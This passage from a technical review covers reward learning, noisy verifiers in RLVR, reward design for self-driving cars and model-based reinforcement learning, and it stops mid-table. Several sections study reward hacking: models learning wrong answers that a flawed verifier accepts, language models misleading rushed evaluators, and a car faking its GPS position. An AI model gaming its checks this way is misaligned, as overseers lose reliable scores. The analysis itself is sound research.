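- true return = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (worth of feature)
- evaluator's score = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (worth of feature)

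Suppose grasping a ball is worth 1, and an evaluator gives a score of 1 to a video in which the hand is only in front of the ball, because they believe the hand is grasping it. A standard learner concludes that having the hand in front of the ball is worth 1. A learner that knows what the evaluator believed concludes instead that grasping is worth 1, and gives the behaviour in the video a return of 0.

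Some ambiguity can remain even if the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. If the evaluator always believes that a grasp is also gentle, and gives videos of grasps a score of 5, the grasp could be worth 5 and the gentleness 0, or the reverse. A video of a rough grasp would resolve this. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to span all the combinations of features that can occur.

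Lang and Forré's method shifts the difficulty to modelling the evaluator's beliefs, which they accept nobody can specify precisely. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this. The problem also occurs outside robotics. In an experiment they cite, language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

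### Progress scored as if it were the goal

An evaluator who sees everything correctly can still give misleading scores. For example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learners that confuse these cases and record a state's value as its reward.

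The main example has three states. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to a halfway state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. From the goal it always returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying in the halfway state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

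Now suppose the evaluators like to see progress, and the learned reward for the halfway state is 5 instead of −1. Staying there appears to earn 5 per step, and full circuits only (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03, so the agent stops halfway and never reaches the goal. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for the halfway state has the same effect, even though the goal is worth 100.

The main theorem concerns a learned reward that is a weighted mixture of the true reward and the value function. If the weight on the value function stays above a fixed minimum, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average when M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a weight of just over 2% is enough.

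Marklund and colleagues also prove that standard preference learning can produce this confusion. Suppose people compare two single-step clips from the same starting state, and their choices reflect the future they expect from each end state. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that only the rewards inside the clips matter, so fitting it to these choices attributes the expectations to reward. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward converges to the value function plus a constant as the data grows without limit, so more data does not correct the error. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

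The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily linger in promising states along the way. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

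Some confusion of this kind is harmless. Marklund and colleagues cite a result about learners that record an action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best available action. Exact advantages leave the best policy unchanged, but approximate versions did badly in tests. Van Roy describes a more direct remedy, in which the choice model adds the value of each clip's final state to its total reward, and the learner estimates both the reward function and the value function from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating the two functions perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a slight mixture causes failure.

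### Errors in the dynamics become errors in the reward

Values depend on the transition model, so separating rewards from values requires some knowledge of what people expect to happen next. Learning rewards and learning dynamics also interact when the agent can't see the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* analyses a learner that first fits transition and sensor models, then uses them to compute its beliefs about the state along each recorded trajectory, and finally fits a reward to people's comparisons using a Bradley-Terry model.

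Suppose the reward is an unknown number μ times the probability that the robot is in room A, and this probability is 0.5 higher in the first of two clips. If the true μ is 4, the reward gap is 2 and people prefer the first clip 88% of the time. The learner's faulty dynamics model makes the probabilities differ by only 0.4. Fitting the same choices then requires μ × 0.4 = 2, which gives an estimate of 5 for μ. More comparisons of these clips would not correct this error.

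The paper proves a bound on the error in the learned reward that has this structure. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with the regularisation (a penalty that stabilises the fit) set as in the theorem, the bound is

error in reward ≲ 1/√N + √(error in beliefs)

where N is the number of comparisons. Extra comparisons shrink the first term but don't directly reduce the second. Once N is roughly 1 divided by the belief error, the two terms are of similar size, and designers gain more by improving the dynamics model.

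This is an upper limit on the error, so some learners may do better. The proof also assumes that the system's past loses influence quickly enough for belief errors to fade, and the experiments use synthetic data. Still, a learner that relies on beliefs can't fit the dynamics roughly and then solve for the reward separately. Van Roy notes that a person may also track the situation using different states from the agent's, in which case the learner has to work out which states are rewarded as well as how large the rewards are.

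### When the dynamics are known exactly

A language model writing a single reply is the opposite extreme. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text with the token added:

P(text + token | text, token) = 1

The transitions are already known and the model has access to the complete state of the text, so the dynamics error in the bound by Timor and colleagues is zero and only the reward error remains. Any difficulty in learning what to write must come from the reward or from the search for good text.

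This holds only within one reply. In a longer conversation, the next state includes the user's answer, which the model has to predict. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* is motivated by this case and treats the user's goals and beliefs as the hidden state.

For many requests, the reward for a reply depends on what the user wanted, which has to be inferred. For mathematics and programming, designers can often avoid this inference by using a verifier, a program that checks the answer, in what they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward then depends on whether the answer is correct, which is usually clear-cut, but verifiers sometimes give the wrong result.

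*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error: false negatives, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, such as 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, and false positives, where it accepts a wrong one. When the verifier is itself a language model, superficial cues or even a single well-chosen token can make it accept a wrong answer. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that rule-based checkers for mathematics often rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

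If the designers know how often each error occurs, they can correct for both on average. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A simple correction is

corrected reward = (verdict − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

where the verdict is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An accepted answer then earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct answers earn 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Kosoy's method of scoring an experiment uses the same principle.

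Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. One removes the bias from the reward in this way, and the other needs only the false-negative rate, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking rejected answers. Both improved results on mathematical reasoning, but learning was faster with the second and remained stable under heavier noise.

### Noise and exploitable errors

Researchers disagree about how much harm an uncorrected verifier does. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training and finds that the outcome depends on

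J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If J is above zero, the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and its errors mainly slow learning. At J = 0, its verdicts contain no information. The verifier with error rates of 10% and 20% has J = 0.7, so a model trained with it should eventually do as well as one trained with a perfect verifier. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary at J = 0.

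Other experiments are less encouraging. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on two small language models trained on school mathematics problems. The gap in accuracy between models trained with clean and noisy verifiers persisted even with much more computing power. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute reports that models can learn to reason from entirely incorrect data. They found that the supposedly incorrect data in those studies contained correct answers, and that truly noisy data made reasoning much worse.

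The type of error also matters. Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, whereas most theories assume that errors are random. In experiments on arithmetic, *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* found that systematic false negatives had much the same effect as random noise, but systematic false positives did not. If a verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, a model can learn to give it consistently.

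Training can then raise the score while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose a model's answers are 60% correct, 5% wrong but accepted, and 35% rejected. After more training, they are 55% correct, 40% wrong but accepted, and 5% rejected. The average reward has risen from 0.65 to 0.95, although fewer answers are correct. The same can happen with the reward models used in chatbot training, because they also score some answers wrongly and the chatbot is trained to raise its scores.

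*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which the reward from a fixed verifier rises while correctness falls. It also shows that what designers observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. For example, a 95% acceptance rate is possible whether 95% or 55% of the answers are correct. Designers also can't be sure of reducing these errors without losing correct answers.

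Their remedy is to audit some of the answers with a more reliable check of correctness and use the results to correct the training. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors, it makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. In experiments that included a language model, auditing only part of the answers was enough to achieve both. An auditor can check the solution to a mathematics problem by working through it, but when success depends on what the user wanted, the auditor, like the verifier, has to infer what that was.

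## Autonomous driving as a test case

A self-driving car is a test case for both premises: that ordinary experience is enough to fit models of the dynamics and the sensors, and that the reward depends on facts the agent never observes. Most of the equations for the car itself come from physics, but the quality of a drive depends partly on what the people in and around the car think of it.

### Checking motion and sensors against logs

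A simple model describes a car by its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading α. The controls are the acceleration a and the turn rate ω. After a short time Δt, the new values are

- x' = x + v cos(α) Δt
- y' = y + v sin(α) Δt
- v' = v + a Δt
- α' = α + ω Δt

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019; HRI stands for human-robot interaction) describes simulated cars with the same variables. Suppose a car is travelling along the x-axis at 10 m/s, with acceleration a = 2 m/s² and turning rate ω = 0.1 radians per second. After a tenth of a second, the model puts it 1 m further on, moving at 10.2 m/s and turned by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree.

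The car's log contains the controls and the state that followed, so engineers can test the model's prediction at every step. If the speed rises by 0.18 m/s on average where the model predicts 0.2, the car is delivering only 90% of the requested acceleration, and the engineers can multiply a by 0.9. They can then take a drive they didn't use for fitting, run ten seconds of its recorded controls through the model, and measure how far the predicted position is from the real one. The equations fail on ice, where a car doesn't go where its wheels point, but engineers can see that failure in the log too.

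A lidar measures distances with laser pulses. A simple model of its reading z at a true distance d is

z = d + b + ε

where b is a constant bias and ε is random noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. If b is 0 and σ is 2 cm, about 95% of readings should be within 4 cm of the true distance. Engineers can check this with a log in which the car passes a building on a surveyed map, provided that they get the car's position from another instrument. Suppose only 85% of the readings are within 4 cm, and the others are mostly far too short and come from rainy days. The lidar is probably detecting raindrops, so the model needs a second term:

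P(z|d) = (1 − w) × P(z | building) + w × P(z | raindrop)

where w is the share of pulses that hit rain. Designers can also add other sensors. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's robotaxis combine lidar with cameras and with radar, which still tracks velocity in heavy rain, fog or dust.

Companies can check a whole simulator in a similar way, by comparing real drives with simulated ones. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Waabi gave its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on its own paired tests.

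### What a good drive depends on

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, list many things that affect the quality of a drive, including progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside. The car can measure some of these about as well as it measures its own speed, but others depend on people:

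- The car can measure its safety margin around a cyclist, but not how close feels dangerous to the cyclist.
- Acceleration is only part of comfort. Late braking can frighten passengers, as Knox and colleagues point out, because for a moment they don't know whether the driver has seen the hazard. The log just shows a safe stop.
- Cutting in front of someone may be legal and save time. The car sees the other driver brake, but not whether that driver found it rude.
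- Driving customs differ between regions, so designers may need several reward functions, or one that takes the region as an input.
- A passenger on the way to a drugstore may urgently need medicine or may only want a snack.

Even progress is hard to define. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. A car that could fake its GPS position would earn the full reward without moving.

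Designers also have to combine these factors into one number. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of them in money, and some already have a price. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. That figure helps designers weigh crashes against travel time, but there is no official figure for how much a particular passenger values a quiet ride on a given trip.

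### Two passengers, one log

Suppose a brisk manoeuvre saves 30 seconds and causes 4 units of discomfort. If a passenger would give up w seconds to avoid one unit of discomfort, the manoeuvre is worth

30 − 4w seconds

Ana, with w = 5, gains the equivalent of 10 seconds, while Ben loses the same amount because his w is 10. The driving logs of their trips are identical. Engineers could use these logs to predict the next such manoeuvre to the centimetre, but they still would not know whether the car should make it.

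Suppose half of all passengers are like Ana and half are like Ben, and each rates the manoeuvre at exactly its worth to them. The average rating is then zero. More ratings make the average more precise but don't change it, so a reward model trained only on the log learns that brisk and gentle driving are equally good. A car given its passenger's w would drive briskly with Ana and gently with Ben, and would gain an average of 5 seconds per trip.

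If the car knew who had given each rating, it could learn each passenger's w, much as the delivery robot could learn about individual houses. Knowing the passenger isn't enough if her w changes from day to day. Ana may have w = 5 when she is late for a train and w = 10 when she isn't, so the car has to ask whether she is in a hurry or find some other sign of it. It could also watch which driving mode she picks, although choices alone don't fully identify a person's preferences.

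### How well do researchers write driving rewards?

Designers can avoid learning the reward by writing it themselves. To see how well this works, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They included every paper they had found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected autonomous driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and asked the researchers for missing details.

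They then applied eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning sign.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for behaviour that usually helps, instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed whether it was safe |
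| 2. Preference order | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | No catastrophic cases; one racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Outcomes that count twice | No total given |
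| 7. Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of 8 whose researchers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | 9 of 10 |

A penalty for changing lanes is an example of shaping. Staying in lane is usually sensible, but the penalty also makes the car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

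For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. That reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car on a 1 km route would earn 501 points by crashing halfway and 0 by staying parked.

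### The crash rate that a reward function accepts

The third check calculates how often a car could crash before it would do better to stay parked. It looks for the probability of success p at which

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. One of the ten papers trains a car to cross junctions. The reward is −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, which gives these returns:

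- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- no movement until the time limit of 20 seconds: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which means roughly 5.06 successful crossings per crash. The crossing that ends in a crash counts as half, and each full crossing is about 20 m long, so the car drives about 5.56 × 20 m, or 0.11 km, per collision. With this reward function, a car that crashed every 110 m would score as well as one that never moved.

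The most cautious of the nine reward functions belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It scores driving above parking as long as the car averages more than 1.02 km per collision. (The article prints a crash return of −515.71 for this case, but the reward function it describes gives about −2,342, which leads to 1.02 km.) Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. The seven reward functions that score a crash above parking favor driving no matter how often the car crashes. One of those seven was written for a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

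The junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require 2,000 km per collision, roughly the level of those drunk teenagers. An agent trained from scratch with that penalty might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection and suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves.

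The review is good evidence that people write poor reward functions even for the visible parts of driving. Anyone can see a crash, and the researchers could have done this calculation themselves, so hidden facts don't explain these failures. The review is much weaker evidence that rewards are hard to learn from data, because nearly all the problems it found were in hand-written rules.

### Other drivers have hidden intentions too

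The motion equations describe only the car. A transition model of a road must also predict whether the driver in the next lane will make room, which depends on an intention that is hidden, like a passenger's hurry. People therefore make both the dynamics and the reward hard to learn. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic in a simulator isn't enough for testing, because the recorded cars don't react when the simulated car brakes or swerves.

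The two kinds of hidden fact still differ in what the log contains. It records within seconds whether the other driver made room, whatever the reason, so the car can correct its prediction, but it never records Ana's w.

However, a log only contains reactions to things the car has done. A car that never merges in front of anyone collects no data on how people respond to merging, and Swamy and colleagues found that this can prevent it from ever learning. In their simulation, a robot car starts in the middle of three lanes. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, and a simulated human driver is approaching from behind. The robot does best by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. The simulated human balances progress against staying in its lane, driving smoothly and keeping away from other cars. The robot is given its own reward function, so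 it mainly has to learn how the human reacts.

Swamy and colleagues compared three approaches:

- A "theory of mind" model assumes that the human is maximising a reward function, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate its weights.
- A black-box model is a neural network that predicts the human's actions without assuming any goals.
- A model-free agent uses a standard algorithm called PPO.

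The researchers first trained both models of the human on data of the human driving alone. The robot with the theory-of-mind model merged in front of the human before it had any data on how the human reacts to other cars. Its model already included the human's wish to avoid collisions, which implies that the human will brake for a merging car.

The black-box model didn't improve with recordings of the human driving near a car at constant speed. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either, because the model predicted almost no reaction from the human, so the robot waited for the human to pass and never recorded the reaction the model had to learn. The black-box model matched the theory-of-mind model only when the researchers added data from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free agent used several orders of magnitude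 more data and still performed far worse.

Ordinary experience was therefore not enough to learn the dynamics in this task. The successful approach also relied on an assumption about what the human wanted, so its transition model contained an estimate of the human's reward function.

### When the model of the human is wrong

Swamy and colleagues also changed the simulated human in eight ways that broke the theory-of-mind model's assumptions. For example, one version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, a third panicked and stopped when a car came close, and an aggressive version tried to stay in front of the robot.

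The theory-of-mind model did better at first with every version. The black-box model caught up in most cases once it had enough data, but never overtook it. The theory-of-mind model also tended to transfer better from the original human to the altered ones.

Some of this success was luck. The theory-of-mind model overestimated how much the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front. With a correct prediction, merging would have looked like a mistake over the robot's short planning horizon, but it earned more reward over the whole drive. In another task, the same error might cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform better in general if they get enough of the right data, and they stress that they tested only one task, with invented human behaviour.

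The robot's reward function covered progress, collisions and position on the road, but not courtesy, so an aggressive merge counted as a success even if the other driver disliked it.

### Where driving world models get their rewards

Driving systems now learn much of their dynamics from video. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to generate both camera and lidar data. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, the World Model can simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. Engineers can also use it to test whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on.

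Waymo uses a separate model, the Critic, to judge the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the simulator and the Critic together train the driving model by reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalizing its actions. Waymo tunes the Critic to detect problems with safety, legality, smoothness and braking comfort, and also uses feedback from riders and local communities to find improvements. Waymo therefore gets its dynamics largely from recordings, while people decide what the Critic should look for.

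Other researchers also separate learning the dynamics from learning the reward. *InDRiVE* (2025) pretrains a driving world model without any rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes other driving agents that learn both from the same records. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) trains such an agent and uses the predicted rewards in imagined rollouts. These agents need a reward in every record, so someone must define the reward beforehand.

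That definition is often a set of rules. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DreamerAD*, start with a video model that predicts the road ahead and speed it up about 80 times, so that a policy can practise inside it. To obtain rewards, they select 256 possible paths close to the one a human driver took. A simulator called NavSim scores each path on eight measures, including collisions, traffic lights, progress and comfort, at half-second intervals up to four seconds ahead. A reward model learns to predict these scores from the imagined scenes. The total reward has the form

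log( product of safety scores × weighted sum of other scores )

with a weight on each safety score as well. If one safety score is close to zero, the logarithm is a large negative number, and no amount of progress or comfort can make up for it. This avoids the error in the CARLA reward, where progress easily outweighed a crash.

The resulting policy set a record of 87.7 on NavSim's benchmark. The benchmark uses largely the same measures as the training labels, so the result shows that an agent can learn these rules well. It doesn't show whether passengers would find the ride comfortable, because NavSim calculates even its comfort score without passenger feedback.

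World models can also replace the handwritten rules. *A Survey* (2025) describes Vista, a driving model whose own simulations are used to assess the quality or safety of a manoeuvre. In the two-passenger example, the simulation would still produce the same future for Ana and Ben.

### Learning from drivers' preferences

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tries to capture such differences between people. Li, Ren and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate many drivers learns average driving, which may suit neither a cautious driver nor an impatient one. To find examples of a particular style, they collect moments when a human driver took over from the car and sort them into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". Their dataset of aggressive driving has about 78,000 frames, compared with 6 million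 in their largest set of ordinary driving.

The reward for a planned path is higher the closer it is to the path of a human with the chosen style:

R = −0.5 × average distance − 0.5 × final distance

Li and colleagues then asked five annotators to compare paths without knowing which model had produced them. In all 199 test scenes, the original model had clearly missed the aggressive style. The annotators rated the model trained with this reward at least as good as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a model trained by further imitation.

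The researchers used human judges because they had found that distance from the human's path is a poor measure of driving style. A car that overtakes a cyclist a little too slowly can be far from that path and still have the right style. Their reward is also a distance, so it has the same weakness.

Other systems use feedback from people more directly. *STAGE* (2026) learns a continuous score for driving style from comparisons between pairs of drives. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a language model to write several reward functions for a racing game, then trains an agent with each of the most promising ones. A vision-language model compares the agents' driving, and a person comments on the best agent before the next round.

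In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), models of different drivers behaved differently in identical scenes, which supports the idea that one reward function can't suit everyone. But inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward, reproduced drivers' styles less well (0.659, where higher is better) than plain imitation (0.681) or the paper's own method (0.706).

A learned reward is harder to test than a motion model. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true reward function, although their sanity checks can catch some errors. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) used human feedback to train agents to cross intersections and make U-turns. No true reward was available for comparison, so people also had to judge how well and how safely the trained agents drove.

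*Drive My Way* (2026) gets some of the information that driving logs lack from the passenger. Its reward is a weighted combination of safety, efficiency and comfort, and the system sets the parameters according to the passenger's instructions and the traffic situation. Experts then review the parameters to make sure the car still drives safely. If Ana says she is late for her train, such a system can give more weight to speed on that trip.

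## Agents that learn the dynamics but only sample the reward

A driving company could train its cars to predict traffic from recordings and ask passengers to rate each trip. The cars would then be hybrid agents, which learn a model of the dynamics but receive rewards only for what they have done. Such a car can simulate many ways of crossing the next junction. It has to score them to choose one, but no passenger has rated any of them.

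The agent can predict rewards for simulated states with a reward model, or learn a value function from the rewards it has observed. It can also end simulated trajectories when they move beyond the states it has experienced. Most algorithms combine these options.

### Filling in the missing rewards

Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, mixes real and imagined experience. In its simplest form it repeats four steps:

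1. Take a real step and record (s, a, r, s').
2. Update the value estimates from this record, as in Q-learning.
3. Update a model that predicts both the next state and the reward.
4. Pick some earlier states and actions, run the model on them, and update the value estimates from its predictions.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five squares. Each run starts in square 3 and ends when the robot enters square 1 or 5. A charger in square 5 gives a reward of 1, every other square gives 0, and γ is 0.9. On its first run the robot visits squares 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a learning rate of 1, Q-learning raises only the estimate for moving right from square 4, which becomes 1. Simulated steps can then raise the estimate for moving right from square 3 to 0.9, and from square 2 to 0.81, before the robot moves again.

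In this version the robot simulates only moves it has already made, so it has observed a real reward for each one. Replaying the stored records would work just as well. A model becomes more useful when it generalises, for example by inferring from a few moves that "right" always shifts the robot by one square. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a version of this for deterministic tasks. An agent that first discards every model that contradicts the data, and then keeps only the value functions that fit a remaining model, can rule out more value functions than an agent that only checks them against the recorded transitions.

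A model that generalises also predicts states for which the agent has no reward data. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Practice* (Janner, 2020) describes a compromise called MBPO. Its neural networks predict the next state and the reward, but it starts each model rollout from a stored state that the agent actually visited and stops after a few steps. Janner keeps the rollouts short because prediction errors build up. Short rollouts also keep the predicted states close to those where the agent received real rewards. On a set of simulated control tasks, MBPO eventually performed as well as the best model-free algorithms, often with a tenth of the data.

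*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) examines seven other tasks, on which MBPO had done no better than an untrained policy. In one of them, where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the real rewards were well above zero but the predicted rewards clustered near zero.

They traced this to the way MBPO trains its networks. Each network predicts both the reward and the change in state, and MBPO doesn't put these targets on a common scale. If a velocity typically varies by 10 units and the reward by 0.1, the velocity counts 10,000 times as much in the squared error, so training does little to improve the reward prediction. MBPO then trains its value function mostly on imagined data, so the false near-zero rewards outnumber the real ones.

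Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled all the targets and had the networks predict the next state instead of the change in state. On the humanoid task, performance improved steadily only with both fixes. With both, MBPO outperformed SAC, the model-free algorithm it builds on, on five of the seven tasks. Every record in these tasks included a reward, so the problem came from how the designers had combined the state and reward predictions, not from hidden information.

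Dreamer depends on its reward model even more, which is why the missed rewards that Lee and colleagues found in RoboDesk hurt it so much. Their remedy, blurring rewards in time, doesn't give the agent any more rewards to learn from, and it doesn't always help. *SLOPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, added blurring to another model-based algorithm, MoDem, and found no significant gain.

### Using the dynamics to describe real states

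An agent can avoid scoring imagined states by using the dynamics only to find a better description of real ones. Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, present such an algorithm, ULD. It works as follows:

1. One network turns the state into a list of numbers, its embedding. Another combines this with the action to give a second embedding, z.
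2. A linear predictor takes z and predicts the next state's embedding, the reward and whether the run has ended. ULD applies it three to five times in a row, following recorded actions, and trains all these parts to match the recording.
3. Separate networks learn a value function and a policy from the embeddings, using the real rewards.
4. Every so often, ULD copies its networks and uses the copies to compute training targets, so that the targets don't shift at every step.

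Every state predicted in step 2 has a matching real state and reward in the recording. A bad reward prediction can spoil the embedding, but unlike in MBPO, it never becomes a training target for the value function. ULD chooses actions with its policy, without planning.

An equivalence theorem motivates this design. Suppose the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, Q(s,a) = z·w. A model-free agent can learn the weights w by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. A model-based agent instead fits weights w_r that predict the reward from z, and a matrix W that predicts the next z. It then adds up the predicted rewards over all future steps:

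w = w_r + γ W w_r + γ² W² w_r + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ w_r

By the theorem, both agents end up with the same w. A case with one feature shows why. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the records give Σz² = 10, Σzz' = 5 and Σzr = 4, where z' is the feature at the next step. The model-based agent finds W = 5/10 = 0.5 and w_r = 4/10 = 0.4, so w = 0.4 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.73. Temporal-difference learning converges to the same number, w = 4 / (10 − 0.9 × 5).

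For a given policy, set of features and batch of records, simulating the future with a linear model therefore does not improve the value estimates. Better features do improve them, and predicting the dynamics is one way to find such features. Accurate reward prediction still matters, because Acharjee and Ravindran's bound on the value error includes the error in predicting the reward from z as well as the error in predicting the next z.

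*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) had proved the same theorem a year earlier for a very similar algorithm, MR.Q, building on a result from 2008. Neither algorithm satisfies the theorem's conditions, since both use non-linear value networks and change the target for the dynamics to keep training stable. Performance depends on these departures. With a linear value function, MR.Q's average Atari score fell by 1.35, on a scale where 1 is human performance.

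Acharjee and Ravindran tested ULD on 80 environments with a single group of settings. Their summary gives these scores, where higher is better:

| | Gym locomotion | Robot control from sensor readings | Robot control from images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ULD** | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| **DreamerV3** (trains in imagination) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| **TD-MPC2** (plans with a learned model) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
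| **PPO** (model-free) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

ULD therefore did about as well as agents that plan or train in imagination, and better on most benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show how much of its performance comes from learning the dynamics. Fujimoto and colleagues came closer to testing that by training MR.Q's embeddings from the value function alone. Scores fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.78 on Atari and by 0.56 on Gym, where 1 is the score of a standard model-free algorithm. But this change removed reward prediction as well as dynamics prediction, so both losses may have contributed to the drop.

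An embedding can also be easy to predict without being useful. If a network gave every state the same embedding, it would predict the next one perfectly, but the embedding would carry no information about the state. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that reducing the prediction error doesn't necessarily make z more informative about the next state. The paper's algorithm, DR.Q, therefore trains the networks to increase the information z shares with the next state as well as to predict accurately. It also favours recent experience in training. DR.Q matched or outperformed strong existing algorithms, including MR.Q, across 73 control tasks.

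### Models trained only on rewards and values

MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, does plan with a learned model, but it doesn't train the model to predict what the agent will see. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analyse a family of training losses that includes MuZero's. In a simple case, the model starts from a real state, follows the recorded actions for m steps and reaches an imagined state. The loss is

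( V(imagined state) − [ r + γ V(next real state) ] )²

where r is the real reward at step m. The loss never compares the imagined state with the real one. The model can therefore leave out the colour of the walls and anything else that doesn't affect the reward, which is a great advantage when the observations are images. It also gives up much of the free data that makes dynamics easy to learn.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives two counterexamples to a loss of this type, which compares predicted rewards with real ones over several steps. In the first, the agent enters a room and pulls one of two levers:

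| Room | Reward for left lever | Reward for right lever |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
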